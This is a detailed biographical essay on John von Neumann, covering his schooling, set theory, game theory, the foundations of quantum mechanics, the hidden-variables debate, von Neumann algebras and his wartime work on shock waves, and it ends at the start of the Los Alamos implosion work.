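# John von Neumann: Life and Work, 1903–1957

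## Education, set theory and the first theorem of game theory, 1903–1928

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born mathematician who spent most of his career in the United States. He began in set theory and logic, gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical basis while in his twenties, and proved the theorem from which game theory grew. During the Second World War he worked on the atomic bomb. Afterwards he directed the construction of an early electronic computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and advised the US government on nuclear weapons. When he died, he was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian body that ran US development of nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

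Much of what later writers repeat about von Neumann comes from three memoirs by mathematicians who knew him. Ulam, a friend of twenty-five years, wrote *John von Neumann* (1958). Bochner wrote a memoir of the same title (1958) for the National Academy of Sciences. *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973), by von Neumann's former assistant Halmos, collects the stories that mathematicians told about him.

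All three are reliable on the mathematics but less so on dates, and for the childhood they mostly repeat hearsay. Halmos writes that von Neumann could divide eight-digit numbers in his head at six, had mastered calculus by eight and was reading Émile Borel's book on the theory of functions by twelve. He also warns that many of the stories are "undocumented and unverifiable". Some are better sourced than others. The *Book Review* of Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography on the blog Astral Codex Ten traces a story about *A Tale of Two Cities* to the mathematician Herman Goldstine, who was there, but a story about a computer only to an unattributed line in a 1957 *Life* obituary. Goldstine also reported that von Neumann, as a small boy, joked with his father in classical Greek. Von Neumann had told him this himself, but the family denied it.

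### School and three universities

Von Neumann was born in Budapest on 28 December 1903, the eldest of three sons in a well-to-do Jewish family. His father, Max, was a banker, and the "von" comes from a minor hereditary title that Emperor Franz Joseph gave Max. Private teachers taught the boy at home until 1914, when he entered the city's Lutheran gymnasium, an academic secondary school.

There the mathematics teacher, László Rátz, told Max that ordinary school mathematics would waste the boy's time, and the two men agreed on private coaching. Sources differ on who did the coaching. Ulam, relying on a letter from a classmate named Fellner, names the university professor József Kürschák as the guide and his younger colleague Michael Fekete as the tutor. According to MacTutor's *János Neumann's student years*, which draws on Norman Macrae's biography, Kürschák gave the job to Gábor Szegő. Halmos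 adds Lipót Fejér. These accounts may all be right, since the boy could have had several tutors.

Von Neumann's first paper, written with Fekete and published in 1922, was about where the zeros of certain polynomials lie. Ulam wrote that von Neumann was "not quite eighteen" when it appeared, but he had turned eighteen the previous December. He was probably seventeen when he submitted it, as reported in MacTutor.

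Max was less keen on mathematics as a living. In a story Halmos retells, the engineer Theodore von Kármán said that Max asked him to talk his son out of it, and that the three settled on chemistry. Von Neumann still enrolled in mathematics at the University of Budapest in 1921, where, according to MacTutor's *John von Neumann*, a strict quota limited the number of Jewish students. But he lived in Berlin until 1923 and then in Zurich, where he studied chemical engineering at the Swiss federal institute of technology (ETH). At the end of each semester he returned to Budapest and passed examinations in courses he had not attended, a practice Ulam calls "somewhat irregular".

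While studying chemistry in Zurich, von Neumann took over the mathematician Hermann Weyl's course when Weyl left town for a while. George Pólya, who also taught there, later said that von Neumann was the only student he was ever afraid of, because when Pólya mentioned an unsolved problem in a lecture, von Neumann would come up afterwards with the solution on a slip of paper.

The sources disagree about when von Neumann received his Zurich degree. Bochner and the American Institute of Physics date it to 1925. Halmos and MacTutor date it to 1926, and the University of Zurich's *John von Neumann Lecture* page places him at the ETH from 1923 to 1926. Ulam says only that the Zurich and Budapest degrees came at about the same time, which is slight evidence for 1926, since everyone who dates the Budapest doctorate puts it in that year. The ETH's own register would settle the date, but neither Bochner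 nor Halmos cites it.

Von Neumann's doctoral thesis, on the axioms of set theory, has also been hard to find. Kaposi (2023), in *Neumann János doktori disszertációja*, a talk at the same Budapest university, showed the archive's record of the doctoral examination and a list of libraries, including Hungary's national library, that had looked for the thesis and not found it.

A Rockefeller fellowship then took him to Göttingen in 1926 to work with David Hilbert, the most influential mathematician in Germany. From there he went to Berlin as a *Privatdozent*, a lecturer with the right to teach but no professorship. Halmos dates this post from 1926, which is too early, because a *Privatdozent* first had to pass a further qualification, the habilitation, and von Neumann completed his in December 1927. *The habilitation of John von Neumann at Friedrich-Wilhelms-Universität in Berlin* (2010) also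 places it in that year. By then he was writing on set theory, games and quantum mechanics at the same time.

### Why sets needed axioms

A set is a collection treated as one object. Georg Cantor created the theory of infinite sets in the late nineteenth century. He and the mathematicians who followed him mostly assumed that any property defines a set, such as the set of even numbers, the set of triangles or the set of all sets. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that this assumption leads to a contradiction.

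Most sets are not members of themselves. The set of even numbers, for instance, is not an even number. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member. Both cases lead to a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a single contradiction makes every statement provable, so the problem affects the whole subject.

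In 1908 Ernst Zermelo proposed a remedy: a property alone would no longer be enough to define a set. Under his axiom of separation, one must start with an existing set A and can then form the set of those members of A that have a given property. Let S be the set of members of A that are not members of themselves. If S were a member of A, Russell's contradiction would return, so S is not a member of A. Russell's argument therefore now proves that every set leaves something out, and so there is no set of all sets.

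### Numbers out of nothing

Von Neumann's first contribution, in 1923, was a definition of the ordinal numbers. An ordinal number marks a position in an ordering, and the ordinals continue past the finite positions (first, second, third and so on) into infinite ones. Cantor had explained ordinals as "order types", meaning what all orderings of the same shape have in common. The natural way to make this precise is to define each type as the collection of all ordered sets of a given shape, but that collection is too large to be a set under Zermelo's axioms. Even the type of a one-member ordering would contain a separate entry for every object there is.

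His solution was to choose one standard specimen of each shape. Each ordinal is the set of all smaller ordinals. Nothing is smaller than 0, so 0 is the empty set, and the rest follow:

- 0 = { }
- 1 = {0} = { { } }
- 2 = {0, 1} = { { }, { { } } }
- 3 = {0, 1, 2} = { { }, { { } }, { { }, { { } } } }

Under von Neumann's definition, the number 3 has exactly three members, and "smaller than" means "is a member of". The definition also covers infinite ordinals. The set of all finite ordinals is the first infinite ordinal, usually written ω, and the set containing all of those and ω itself is the next one, ω + 1. Ulam reports that von Neumann was rather proud of having written the paper without using three dots to mean "and so on". The paper also sketches a rigorous basis for transfinite induction, the method of defining something step by step along the ordinals. Von Neumann later insisted that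 nobody had properly justified the method before. Halmos calls the definition of ordinals the one "now universally adopted", which is still true.

### Too big to be a set

Von Neumann next set out to rebuild the axioms of set theory. Abraham Fraenkel, a set theorist at Marburg, told Ulam that around 1922 or 1923 Erhard Schmidt, acting for the journal *Mathematische Zeitschrift*, sent him a long manuscript by an author he had never heard of and asked for his opinion because it seemed incomprehensible. Fraenkel did not claim to have understood all of it, but he understood enough to recognise, as he put it, the lion by its claw. He invited von Neumann to Marburg and advised him to write something more informal first, to prepare readers for the technical version.

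That more accessible essay appeared in 1925 in a journal that Fraenkel helped edit. The long manuscript, which Fraenkel identifies as the eventual dissertation, was not published until 1928. Fraenkel was recalling these events more than thirty years later, so his "around" should be read as marking an approximate date, but the two publications support his order of events.

Von Neumann allowed the collections that led to paradoxes to exist but restricted how they could be used. His system has two sorts of object, roughly sets and properties of sets. Every property of sets has its collection, but some of these collections are too big to be sets, and a collection that is not a set cannot be a member of anything. One of these is Russell's R, the collection of all sets that are not members of themselves. R is therefore not a member of itself, and this no longer leads to a contradiction, because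 R contains only sets and R is not a set.

Von Neumann proposed a bold axiom to determine which collections are too big to be sets. A collection is too big exactly when its members can be matched one-to-one with everything there is, so any smaller collection is a set.

This axiom implies the axiom of choice, which Zermelo had to assume separately and which many mathematicians distrusted. If the collection of all ordinals were a set, it would itself be an ordinal, and so a member of itself and smaller than itself, which is absurd. (This is the Burali-Forti paradox, which is older than Russell's.) So the ordinals are too many to form a set, and by von Neumann's axiom they match one-to-one with the whole universe. The ordinals come in an order in which every non-empty collection has a first member, and the matching carries that order over to everything else. Given any family of non-empty sets,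 you can then pick one member from each by always taking the first.

In a later paper von Neumann showed that the more usual axioms, including choice, imply the axiom in turn, so it cannot introduce a contradiction unless they already contain one. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel admired it as a "maximum principle", under which, roughly, any set exists unless its existence would lead to an inconsistency of a certain definite kind. He based his own system on von Neumann's when he worked on the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. Von Neumann's full list of axioms was finite and filled little more than a page, whereas Zermelo's separation is an infinite list, with one axiom for each property.

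Von Neumann was less satisfied with his axioms than his admirers were. He conceded in the 1925 paper that they looked somewhat arbitrary and that nobody could use them to show that the paradoxes were gone. He concluded that objections to set theory remained and that no known approach avoided them. Ulam calls this "perhaps a vague forecast" of what Gödel later proved, but that looks like hindsight, given what von Neumann tried next.

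### Hilbert's programme and Gödel

Hilbert planned to end such doubts for good. He would first write mathematics as a formal system, in which statements are strings of symbols and a proof is a sequence of strings that follows fixed rules. He would then study those strings like positions in chess and show, by simple and finite reasoning that no sceptic could reject, that no sequence that follows the rules ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Mathematicians could then use infinite sets safely, because the proof of consistency would not rely on them.

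Wilhelm Ackermann, a student of Hilbert, had offered such a proof. In a 1927 paper, von Neumann pointed out that it did not work for classical analysis, the theory of real numbers and functions, and replaced it with a rigorous proof for a smaller system. According to Ulam, this was close to the limit of what Hilbert's methods can reach. At the time, however, von Neumann conjectured that the same method would work for all of analysis, so he probably had not foreseen Gödel's result in 1925.

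Gödel announced the first part of that result in September 1930, at a conference in Königsberg, with von Neumann in the audience. He showed that in any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted. To do this, Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, G has no proof.

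Von Neumann went home and took the argument one step further. The reasoning "if the system is consistent, then G has no proof" can be carried out inside the system. So if the system could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency. And if the whole of arithmetic cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent, the more limited reasoning that Hilbert wanted to rely on is unlikely to prove it either.

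Von Neumann wrote to Gödel about the theorem in November 1930, but Gödel had already found it and submitted it for publication. Von Neumann replied that he would not publish. In their letters, von Neumann took the question of foundations to be settled in the negative, while Gödel thought there might be finite reasoning that no single formal system captures.

In a later talk that Halmos quotes, von Neumann said of the episode that his views on absolute mathematical truth had changed "humiliatingly easily", and three times in succession. He was somewhat less gloomy near the end of his life, when he suggested to Ulam in conversations that Gödel's discovery ought to lead to a new understanding of what formal systems are for. Ulam saw the influence of this early work in von Neumann's plans for computers.

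### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann's paper on the theory of games dates from the same few years. Dieudonné, in *Von Neumann, Johann (or John)*, dates it to 1926, while Bochner gives 1928. They probably differ because von Neumann lectured on the result in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928.

Take a game with two players and finitely many strategies, in which whatever one wins the other loses. A strategy here means a complete plan covering every situation that might come up, so that even a long card game reduces to each player secretly picking one plan. Players may also pick at random, with whatever probabilities they like, which makes a *mixed* strategy. Write E(p, q) for the first player's average winnings when the first player uses the mixture p and the second uses the mixture q. Von Neumann proved that

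max over p of min over q of E(p, q) = min over q of max over p of E(p, q).

The left side is the largest payoff the first player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. The right side is the smallest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. The left side clearly cannot exceed the right. The hard part is proving that the two are always equal. This common number is called the value of the game.

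Matching pennies shows why the randomness matters. Each player lays down a coin. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the players must choose heads or tails outright, the first player can guarantee only −1, since an opponent who guesses the choice will mismatch it. For the same reason, the second player can guarantee only that the loss will be no more than 1. There is a gap between these two values, −1 and 1, so the players have no stable way to play.

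Now let the first player show heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and working out the average gives

E = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If p is anything other than one half, the second player can choose q to make E negative. If p is exactly one half, E is 0 whatever q is. So the first player can guarantee 0 and no more. By the same reasoning, the second player can limit the loss to 0, so there is no longer a gap between what the two players can guarantee.

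The best mixture is harder to guess when the stakes are uneven. If the first player wins 2 for matching heads and the other payoffs stay the same, he should show heads only two times in five, even though matching heads wins more. This mixture earns an average of 2/5 × 2 − 3/5 = 1/5 against heads and −2/5 + 3/5 = 1/5 against tails. The second player can hold the average loss to 1/5 with the same mixture, so the value of the game is 1/5.

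The general proof of the minimax theorem is von Neumann's, but accounts differ on how much he owed to Borel. Ulam says that a paper by Borel on the minimax property led von Neumann to the subject. Dieudonné credits Borel with the idea of a strategy a few years earlier, yet says von Neumann created the theory "out of nowhere". Bochner is more reliable here because he goes back to the printed paper. He finds that Borel, Zermelo and Hugo Steinhaus had anticipated most of the concepts, including mixed strategies. He also finds that von Neumann cited a very recent note by Borel in a footnote *added in proof*, and that Borel's note proposed the theorem without proving it. That note can hardly have led von Neumann to the subject, since he cited it only when the paper was in proof, but Borel's earlier writings may have.

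Another very brief footnote mentioned a likeness to problems in economics. Von Neumann later developed this idea with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Economic life has more than two parties, and they form alliances, so the book treats each possible coalition as one player and everyone outside it as the opponent. The 1928 theorem then gives a numerical value for what the coalition is worth. Much of the book addresses the harder question of how the coalition's members divide the winnings. Princeton University Press expected to lose money on the book but published it for the sake of scholarship, then had to reprint it in 1947 and 1953.

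## Quantum mechanics, operator algebras and the move to Princeton, 1926–1942

In the winter of 1926–27, when von Neumann lectured on his minimax theorem in Göttingen, Hilbert was giving a course there on quantum mechanics, the new theory of atoms. Physicists had two versions of the theory that agreed wherever anyone could compare them, but nobody had found the mathematical structure they shared.

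Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan had replaced quantities such as position and momentum with infinite matrices, which are square tables of numbers whose product depends on the order of multiplication. Erwin Schrödinger instead described an electron by a wave function, which gives a complex number for each point in space, and replaced the quantities with operations on that function, such as differentiation. Both versions require solving an eigenvalue problem, which means finding the numbers w for which Hf = wf has a non-zero solution f. Here H represents the energy, and the numbers w are the energies the atom can have. Schrödinger had shown that the two methods agree for electrons bound in atoms, but matrices were poorly suited to free electrons, whose energy can take any value in a continuous range.

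Jordan and Paul Dirac had each worked out a scheme that covered both versions, but both schemes had a mathematical problem, which Duncan (2024) explains in *Von Neumann's 1927 Trilogy on the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics. Annotated Translations*. Jordan's scheme used amplitudes, complex numbers whose squared sizes are probabilities. For continuous quantities, some of these amplitudes had to be Dirac's delta function, which is zero everywhere except at one point but has a total area of 1 under it. No function has both properties, because the area over a single point is zero, and von Neumann called the combination "absurd". The delta function also can't be meaningfully squared to get a probability. Laurent Schwartz gave such objects a rigorous definition only about two decades later.

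Von Neumann and the physicist Lothar Nordheim helped Hilbert turn Jordan's scheme into a set of axioms. Their joint paper, which appeared in 1928, still relied on the delta function. By then von Neumann had published three papers of his own that made the joint paper obsolete. Nordheim later said that von Neumann's brains "always worked on roller bearings".

### One space for both theories

Matrices act on sequences of numbers, and Schrödinger's operations act on functions. In his first paper, submitted in May 1927, von Neumann kept only the sequences x₁, x₂, … for which |x₁|² + |x₂|² + … is finite, and only the functions f for which the integral of |f|² is finite. An older theorem by Frigyes Riesz and Ernst Fischer matches these sequences and functions one-to-one, preserving lengths and angles. The two versions of quantum mechanics were therefore set in two copies of the same Hilbert space,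 a space of vectors, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles are defined.

Von Neumann axiomatized Hilbert space without referring to sequences or functions. He said the name was customary, but Duncan knows of no earlier use in print and points out that Erhard Schmidt had described the space in 1908.

In von Neumann's version of quantum mechanics, the state of a physical system is a vector φ of length 1. An operator is a rule that turns each vector into another, and each measurable quantity is represented by a self-adjoint operator. A finite matrix is self-adjoint if reflecting it across its diagonal and taking complex conjugates leaves it unchanged, which guarantees that its eigenvalues are real. The operator's eigenvalues are the possible results of a measurement. The probability of each result is the squared length of the part of φ that lies along the matching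 eigenvectors.

The spin of an electron is the simplest case because it needs only two dimensions. Measuring spin along any axis gives +1 or −1, in suitable units. A pair of numbers (a, b) represents the state. The operator for spin along the z axis turns (a, b) into (a, −b), and the operator for spin along the x axis turns (a, b) into (b, a).

Suppose the state is (0.8, 0.6). The eigenvectors for z are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a measurement along z gives +1 with probability 0.64 and −1 with probability 0.36. For x, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The component of the state along the first has length 1.4/√2, so +1 has probability 1.96/2 = 0.98 and −1 has probability 0.02. The average along x is therefore 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

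There is a quicker way to the average. Apply the operator to the state and take the inner product of the result with the state, written (Rφ, φ). For spin along x this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, as before. If the state itself is uncertain, one averages again over the possible states. Von Neumann packed their probabilities into a single operator U, now called the density operator, and the rule becomes

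average of R = Tr(UR),

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. His second paper derived this rule from a few assumptions about measurements on large collections of systems, and the third used it to work out the entropy of such collections.

### Operators without a bound

Hilbert's theory covered only bounded operators, which have a limit on how far they can stretch a vector of length 1. Position, momentum and energy have no such limit, since an electron can be any distance away.

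An unbounded operator cannot act on every vector. For a particle on a line, the position operator multiplies f(x) by x. The function 1/(1 + |x|) belongs to the Hilbert space because the area under its square is 2. But multiplying it by x gives a function that stays close to 1 or −1 far from the origin, so its length is infinite. The definition of an unbounded operator must therefore specify which vectors it applies to.

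Position has no eigenvectors in the Hilbert space either, because they would have to be delta functions. Von Neumann instead used projections, which serve the same purpose. A projection keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and discards the rest. The projection for position in a given interval leaves f unchanged inside the interval and sets it to 0 elsewhere. The squared length of the result is the integral of |f|² over the interval, which is the probability of finding the particle there.

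In 1927 von Neumann could construct these projections for position and momentum but did not know whether other unbounded operators had them. He answered this question in a long paper that Bochner dates to 1929. A self-adjoint operator always has such a family of projections, but a merely symmetric one, for which (Af, g) = (f, Ag) whenever A is defined on both vectors, may not. For a particle that can move only on a half-line, momentum is symmetric but not self-adjoint, and no choice of the vectors on which it is defined makes it self-adjoint. According to Bochner, Schmidt helped von Neumann clarify the distinction.

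Bochner thought that other specialists could have done all of this. One of them was Riesz, who wondered in the introduction to his comment on the new theory what he had been doing all those years.

### The argument against hidden variables

In 1932, von Neumann collected this work in the book *Mathematische Grundlagen der Quantenmechanik* (Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics). The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in Nathanson's *Three Questions About John von Neumann* (2023), said that the book made quantum mechanics mathematically respectable but that nobody in the physics journals referred to it. One argument in it nevertheless became famous among physicists.

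Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for most measurements. The theory of gases also uses probabilities, but only because nobody can keep track of every molecule. Perhaps a quantum state is incomplete in the same way, and further "hidden variables" fix every result in advance. If so, one could in principle sort an ensemble (a large collection of systems in the state φ) into smaller ensembles in which every quantity has one definite value.

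Von Neumann argued that no such sorting is possible. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out his four assumptions, under his own labels:

- A′: Every quantity has an average in each ensemble, and a quantity that cannot be negative has a non-negative average.
- B′: Averages add. The average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if no experiment can measure R and S together.
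- I: Each quantity has its own operator, and a function of the quantity, such as its square, has the same function of the operator.
- II: The operator for a sum of quantities is the sum of their operators.

From these he proved that the averages in any ensemble must follow the rule Tr(UR) for some U. The projection onto a single direction φ is a quantity whose only possible values are 0 and 1. If every quantity had a definite value throughout the ensemble, the average of this projection, (Uφ, φ), would have to be 0 or 1 for each φ. Because the average changes continuously as φ turns, it would have to be the same for every direction. But the averages over a complete set of perpendicular directions must add up to 1, which is impossible if they are all 0 or if there are two or more and they are all 1. Therefore no ensemble gives every quantity a definite value.

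Von Neumann concluded that "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical description to be possible.

The disputed assumption is B′, which requires the average of a sum of quantities to equal the sum of their averages. Measuring spin along x or along y gives +1 or −1, and no experiment measures both at once. The sum of the two operators is √2 times the operator for spin along the diagonal between the axes, so its possible values are +√2 and −√2. Quantum averages satisfy B′. In the state (0.8, 0.6), for example, spin along x averages 0.96, spin along y averages 0, and their sum averages 0.96 because about 84% of measurements of it give +√2. But in an ensemble where every quantity has a definite value, each average is just that value. B′ would then require +√2 or −√2 to be the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, which is impossible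 because such sums can only be 2, 0 or −2.

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and mathematician, published the objection in 1935. She wrote that averages add in every ensemble that a quantum state describes because of how the operators work, but this does not show that they also add in smaller ensembles picked out by some undiscovered feature. Assuming that they do means assuming that no such feature exists, which is what von Neumann had set out to prove. Hardly anyone noticed her objection, and Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate*, suggests that her being young, a woman and an outsider may have contributed. He finds physicists still citing the proof in *Nature* in the mid-1940s.

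In 1952 David Bohm published a deterministic theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics, in which a wave guides particles that always have positions. The Northern Irish physicist John Bell could see that something was wrong with von Neumann's proof, but he knew no German and couldn't read it. According to *The Depth and Breadth of John Bell's Physics*, he was inclined for a while to believe Born, who accepted the proof. In 1966 Bell published the same objection as Hermann, without knowing of her work, along with a hidden-variable model for a single spin.

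In a simplified model of this kind, the hidden variable λ is a random number between −1 and 1, and spin along any axis is +1 if λ is below the quantum average for that axis and −1 otherwise. Over many trials, every axis then has the right average. Now take the state (0.8, 0.6) and let λ be 0.5. Spin along x is +1, since 0.5 is below 0.96, and spin along y is −1, since 0.5 is above 0. Along the diagonal between x and y, the quantum average is about 0.68, so the spin is +1 and the sum of the x and y operators has the value √2. But the separate values for x and y add up to 0. B′ therefore fails for this and every other value of λ, although it holds on average over all of them.

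Bell also proved a better theorem, in which he required averages to add only for quantities that can be measured together. It still rules out definite values if the Hilbert space has at least three dimensions. Bell himself pointed out that definite values remain possible if the result for one quantity depends on what else is measured with it.

Bell later called von Neumann's proof "foolish", but two philosophers of physics have defended it. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, reads B′ as a definition. If no experiment measures R and S together, R + S still needs a meaning, and B′ defines it as the quantity whose average is always the sum of the averages of R and S. Von Neumann gave the example of the energy of an electron in an atom, which physicists determine from the light it emits, not by adding a measured position term to a measured momentum term. He can therefore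 hardly have missed that individual values do not add. For Bub, the proof shows that a hidden-variable theory must break the link between familiar quantities and their operators. Bohm's theory does this, since it allows a particle in a closed box to be at rest even though a measurement of its momentum will give a non-zero result.

Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, adds that von Neumann is more careful in his introduction than in the sentence Bell attacked, saying only that hidden variables would conflict with certain basic postulates of quantum mechanics.

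Mermin and Schack reply that assumption II already defines the sum, through the operators, so B′ is a real claim and can be false. The model above shows that the two sides disagree about what "the sum of x and y" means. When λ is 0.5, the sum is 0 if the values are added and √2 if the operator is used. Assumption II fails under the first meaning and B′ under the second. The predictions of quantum mechanics hold either way, so von Neumann's "objectively false" was too strong. Bub and Dieks are probably right that he knew values do not add. But he blamed I and II for the conflict and never considered giving up B′, and on that point Hermann and Bell have the stronger argument.

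### Princeton

By the time the book came out, von Neumann was spending much of each year in the United States. He had moved from Berlin to Hamburg in 1929, still as a *Privatdozent*. Ulam recalls that he expected three professorships to fall vacant in Germany in the next three years, while some forty lecturers were hoping for one. He also thought politics would soon make intellectual work very difficult.

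Oswald Veblen, who was recruiting for Princeton University's mathematics department, cabled the same offer to von Neumann and to the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend from school in Budapest. The offer was $3,000 a semester plus $1,000 for travel, about eight times what Wigner was earning in Berlin, and Wigner at first thought it was a transmission error. Nathanson, who quotes this story, dates the offers to 1931, but that must be too late, because Ulam and Bochner both place von Neumann in Princeton in 1930. Other accounts give 1929, perhaps because they count from the invitation rather than the arrival. Ulam also says that von Neumann became a permanent professor at the university in 1931, while Bochner lists him as a visitor until 1933.

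According to its minutes, the Institute for Advanced Study, a new research centre in Princeton, appointed von Neumann professor in its School of Mathematics on 28 January 1933. The post began on 1 April and paid $10,000 a year. He was 29 and the youngest of the permanent professors, who soon included Albert Einstein and Hermann Weyl. In 1937 he became a US citizen, and he and Marietta Kövesi, whom he had married in 1930, divorced. In 1938 he married Klára Dán, who later became one of the first people to write programs for electronic computers.

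In 1954 von Neumann named his work on quantum mechanics, the theory of operators and the ergodic theorem as his most important, leaving out set theory and game theory. Bochner, who records the same list, agreed about operators, but his own top three also included the theory of almost periodic functions on groups, which won von Neumann the Bôcher Prize.

Physicists studying a gas take a shortcut by replacing the average of a quantity over a very long time with its average over all the states the gas could be in. The ergodic theorem concerns this shortcut. In 1931 von Neumann proved that the long-run averages converge, in the sense that their mean squared distance from a limit shrinks to zero. He also proved that this limit is the average over all states if the system cannot stay for ever in just one part of them.

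Von Neumann took the idea of treating mechanical motion as an operator on a Hilbert space from Bernard Koopman. George Birkhoff, who knew of von Neumann's result, then proved a stronger theorem, which showed that the averages converge along almost every individual path. Birkhoff published his theorem in 1931, and von Neumann's paper appeared in 1932. Nathanson considers Birkhoff's theorem the more fundamental of the two.

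### Dimensions that are not whole numbers

Much of von Neumann's work on operator theory concerns what he called rings of operators, now known as von Neumann algebras. A von Neumann algebra is a collection of bounded operators closed under addition, multiplication, adjoints and a suitable kind of limit. He published his first paper on them before he left Germany. The main work began in 1935, when F. J. Murray came to the Institute as a research fellow, and their joint papers began to appear in 1936. Bochner calls the theory von Neumann's masterwork, though heavy to read, and insists that Murray was a real partner.

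Murray and von Neumann concentrated on factors, the von Neumann algebras in which only multiples of the identity commute with every element. All other von Neumann algebras can be built from factors. To compare factors, they studied the projections in each one, counting two projections as equal in size if some operator in the factor maps the subspace of one onto the subspace of the other without changing lengths. They proved that every projection has a dimension, and that the possible dimensions in a factor follow one of three patterns. In type I they are whole numbers, as in ordinary geometry. In type II they fill a continuous range. In type III every projection except zero has infinite dimension.

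One can build an example of type II from ordinary matrices. If the dimension of a projection is measured as a fraction of the whole space, the possible dimensions among 2 × 2 matrices are 0, ½ and 1. Each 2 × 2 matrix can be turned into a 4 × 4 matrix by placing two copies of it along the diagonal. A projection of dimension ½ still has dimension ½, since it covers two dimensions out of four, but the 4 × 4 matrices also include projections of dimension ¼ and ¾. Doubling again gives eighths. If the doubling continues forever and the limits are added, every number from 0 to 1 is the dimension of some projection. The result is the hyperfinite factor of type II₁, where the 1 means that the whole space has finite dimension. Von Neumann went on to develop a "continuous geometry" with no points or lines, only subspaces whose dimensions vary in this way, and lectured on it to the American Mathematical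 Society in 1937.

In 1976 the French mathematician Alain Connes suggested that every type II₁ factor, except some extremely large ones, resembles the hyperfinite one in a certain sense. Alekseev, Liu and Thom (2026), in *Spectral gap, internality of relative commutants, and non-hyperlinear groups*, describe the question as whether finite matrices can always approximate a finite set of operators from such an algebra, so that the traces of their products are nearly the same.

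Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen refuted Connes' conjecture in 2020 with a theorem from computer science. They studied games in which a referee questions two players who share entangled quantum particles but cannot talk to each other. They proved that no algorithm can estimate the players' best chance of winning in every such game. If Connes had been right, an algorithm could have done this by trying larger and larger matrices to approach the answer from below, while running a second calculation that approached it from above, until the two met. *An Explicit Polynomial Counterexample to Connes' Embedding Conjecture* (2026) gives a specific polynomial that distinguishes certain operators from matrices of every size.

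Another well-known question about these factors, still open in the summer of 2026, was whether free groups with different numbers of generators give different factors. The free group on n generators consists of all strings of n symbols and their inverses, where the only rule is that a symbol cancels its own inverse. In a Hilbert space with one dimension for each string, multiplying by a string permutes the dimensions, and the operators that do this generate a type II₁ factor, L(Fₙ). Murray and von Neumann showed in 1943 that these free group factors differ from the hyperfinite one. Most specialists expected that they also differ from one another.

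An AI model at OpenAI proved that all the free group factors are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure whatever the number of generators, from two upwards. The preprint is dated 23 September 2026 and belongs to the collection that OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the method. From three generators upwards, the proof finds n elements inside L(Fₙ₊₁) that generate all of it and are as independent of each other as the generators of Fₙ. Earlier results by Ken Dykema and Florin Rădulescu then cover the remaining cases. The proof also has a version for the proof checker Lean.

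In October, Shlyakhtenko's *On the Isomorphism of Semicircular Algebras* (2026) reworked the argument into a self-contained proof of a stronger result. Roughly, he shows that one can rearrange the larger algebra so that any chosen element moves as close as one likes to the smaller algebra, while any finite set of elements in the smaller one hardly moves. Repeating this infinitely many times turns the smaller algebra into the larger. He contrasts his result with an older theorem by Mihai Pimsner and Dan Voiculescu. They showed that algebras built from the free group's own operators, using only a stricter kind of limit than von Neumann's, are not isomorphic if they have different numbers of generators. Shlyakhtenko uses the same stricter limit but starts from semicircular operators, which also generate the free group factors. With these, the number of generators makes no difference as long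 as there are at least two.

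## The atomic bomb project and the first stored-program computers, 1940–1952

Von Neumann took up the physics of explosions while he and Murray were still publishing on factors. In 1940 he joined the scientific advisory committee of the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, and in 1941 he also began advising the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. Both wanted to know how the blast from bombs and shells travels. One problem he studied was how a blast wave reflects when it hits the ground at a slant. The reflected wave can catch up with the original and merge with it to form a stronger wave, so a bomb may do more damage if it bursts above the ground.

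The equations for strong waves are non-linear. With quiet sounds, the sum of two solutions is another solution, so mathematicians can build complicated waves out of simple ones. Strong waves don't add up this way, because compressed air carries a wave faster, so the back of the wave gains on the front.

A toy model shows how a smooth solution can break down. Suppose each part of a wave keeps moving at its own speed, with the part at position 0 moving at speed 2 and the part at position 1 at speed 1. After one unit of time both are at position 2, so the wave has two different values in one place. In a real gas, a shock forms, which is a sudden jump in pressure. There is rarely a formula for what follows. Ulam wrote that these equations resist even qualitative insight, and that numerical work seemed to von Neumann the best way to get a feeling for them.

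Numerical work means replacing the gas with a finite number of points and calculating their motion in short time steps. Shocks cause trouble here too, because the equations fail at a jump. In 1950 von Neumann and the physicist Robert Richtmyer published a remedy. They added a small artificial friction that spreads each jump over a few points, so that the same arithmetic works everywhere. Von Neumann had already been interested in calculation for years. On a visit to England in 1943 he saw the accounting machines that the Nautical Almanac Office used for its tables, and he wrote to Veblen that he had developed "an obscene interest" in computational techniques.

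### Implosion

That autumn J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the secret bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, invited von Neumann to become a consultant. The laboratory's main plan was a gun that would fire one piece of nuclear material into another. Implosion, squeezing the material with surrounding explosives until it can sustain a chain reaction, was a sideline. Richard Tolman had suggested it in 1942, and Seth Neddermeyer was testing it on a small scale.

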